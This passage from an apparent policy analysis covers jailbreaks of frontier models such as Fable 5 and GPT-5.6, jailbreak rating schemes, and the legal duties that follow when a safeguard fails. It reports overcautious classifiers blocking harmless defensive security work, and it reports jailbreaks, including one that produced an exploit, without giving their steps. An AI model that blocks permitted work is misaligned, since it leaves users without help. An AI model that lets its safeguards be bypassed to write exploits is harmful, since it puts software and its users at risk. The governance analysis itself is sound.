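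Other developers have taken up the idea. In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style rating system. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), it grades jailbreaks on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. Developers would still be doing the rating, although the proposal comes from an industry body instead of one company.

There is no public sign that any government has adopted Anthropic's scale. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that in August the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models but decided not to release it. So outsiders can't tell how the framework treats jailbreaks.

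### What the safety margin costs

As a precaution, Fable 5's classifiers block requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic made this safety margin larger than for any earlier model, so a request has to look clearly safe to get through.

Anthropic says that Amazon's jailbreak stayed within the margin. Anthropic's published list of what the classifiers cover supports this for most of the report, since finding flaws that other models can find counts as low-risk. But writing exploits counts as high-risk, and Fable 5 is supposed to block it. The one exploit demonstration therefore seems to have gone beyond the margin, even if it helped nobody because Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit.

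The safety margin also restricts harmless users. The experts' open letter called Fable 5's guardrails "a source of humor in the cyber community on launch day", when security workers couldn't get the model to do basic defensive tasks. The Resilient Cyber newsletter's writer asked Fable 5 for recent research on jailbreaks and got an answer from Opus 4.8 instead.

Most of the users a strict classifier interrupts will be harmless, because attackers are rare. Suppose Fable 5's classifiers fire in 5% of sessions, the upper end of Anthropic's estimate, and one session in 10,000 is malicious. Even if the classifiers caught every malicious session, only one in 500 of the interrupted sessions would be malicious. Sending the flagged requests to Opus 4.8 reduces the disruption, but users still lose the better model for that task.

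Besides inconveniencing defenders, guardrails can leave software flaws undiscovered. After Fable 5's return, Moussouris argued that bugs don't disappear just because a model's guardrails make them harder to find. If a defender gives up looking for a flaw, it stays in the software until somebody else finds it.

Each repair can also make the classifier block more harmless requests, as the one in June did. If a standard required a repair after every minor bypass, a model could gradually become useless for security work without becoming much safer. A developer that reports a block rate such as 99% should therefore also report how many more harmless requests the new classifier blocks. For the June repair, Anthropic acknowledged an increase but didn't give a number.

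### How the government handled GPT-5.6

On June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 and gave access only to a small group of trusted partners. The government had asked for the limited release, reportedly because of similar concerns about hacking. OpenAI called the arrangement a "short-term step" that shouldn't become the "long-term default", and released the models more widely in July.

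The contrast with Fable 5 suggests that the government did not apply one standard. AISI's universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards were much broader than what Amazon is known to have found in Fable 5, yet they delayed GPT-5.6 at most, while the narrower jailbreak led to Fable 5's worldwide shutdown. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a later jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, and no public order against that model is known to have followed.

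The government could defend the difference. AISI's testers had better access than attackers do, and OpenAI worked on fixes. Officials also considered Mythos more dangerous than other models. But on that reasoning, the model's abilities did more to trigger the order than the jailbreak's severity did.

The GPT-5.6 release does show that a strict standard is less disruptive when applied before launch. Holding a model back for a few weeks delays its benefits but doesn't interrupt work that people already depend on. President Trump's executive order of June 2 had set up a voluntary version of this, under which developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. The arrangement is less voluntary than it sounds. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow it.

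### Legal duties after a safeguard fails

California and the European Union both regulate frontier developers, but neither automatically requires a developer to withdraw a model because someone has jailbroken it.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. As enacted in 2025, it gives them 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized and injuries caused by a loss of control over a model. A jailbreak that has hurt nobody generally doesn't qualify, so the Amazon report probably created no duty to report.

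SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that learned its safeguards were far weaker than it had claimed would take a legal risk by repeating the claim. The effect of these provisions depends largely on how California applies them, and Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that the state's choices will affect AI governance elsewhere in the US and abroad.

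The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closer to letting a new finding void a safety case. Companies can sign the code to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise safeguards that are robust enough against attacks such as jailbreaking, and they explain to the EU's AI Office why a model's remaining risks are acceptable. If they have good reason to think something has materially undermined this justification, they must update it. If the risks are no longer acceptable, they must strengthen the safeguards or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

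OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet both sets of rules, describes how the company does this. For each model the framework covers, OpenAI documents why the risks are acceptable and the "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". It also has an incident plan for investigating reports, containing the problem and notifying the authorities when the law requires it.

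A developer could prevent some of the kind of argument that followed the Amazon report by stating before release when it would suspend a model. For example, it might commit to suspending the model if a jailbreak let it find flaws that no other public model could find, and to testing for this within 48 hours of any credible report. But the developer writes these conditions itself and could make them so demanding that only a disaster would meet them. Anthropic had said at launch that it expected people to find narrow jailbreaks of Fable 5, so Amazon's finding alone probably would not have met any condition Anthropic had set.
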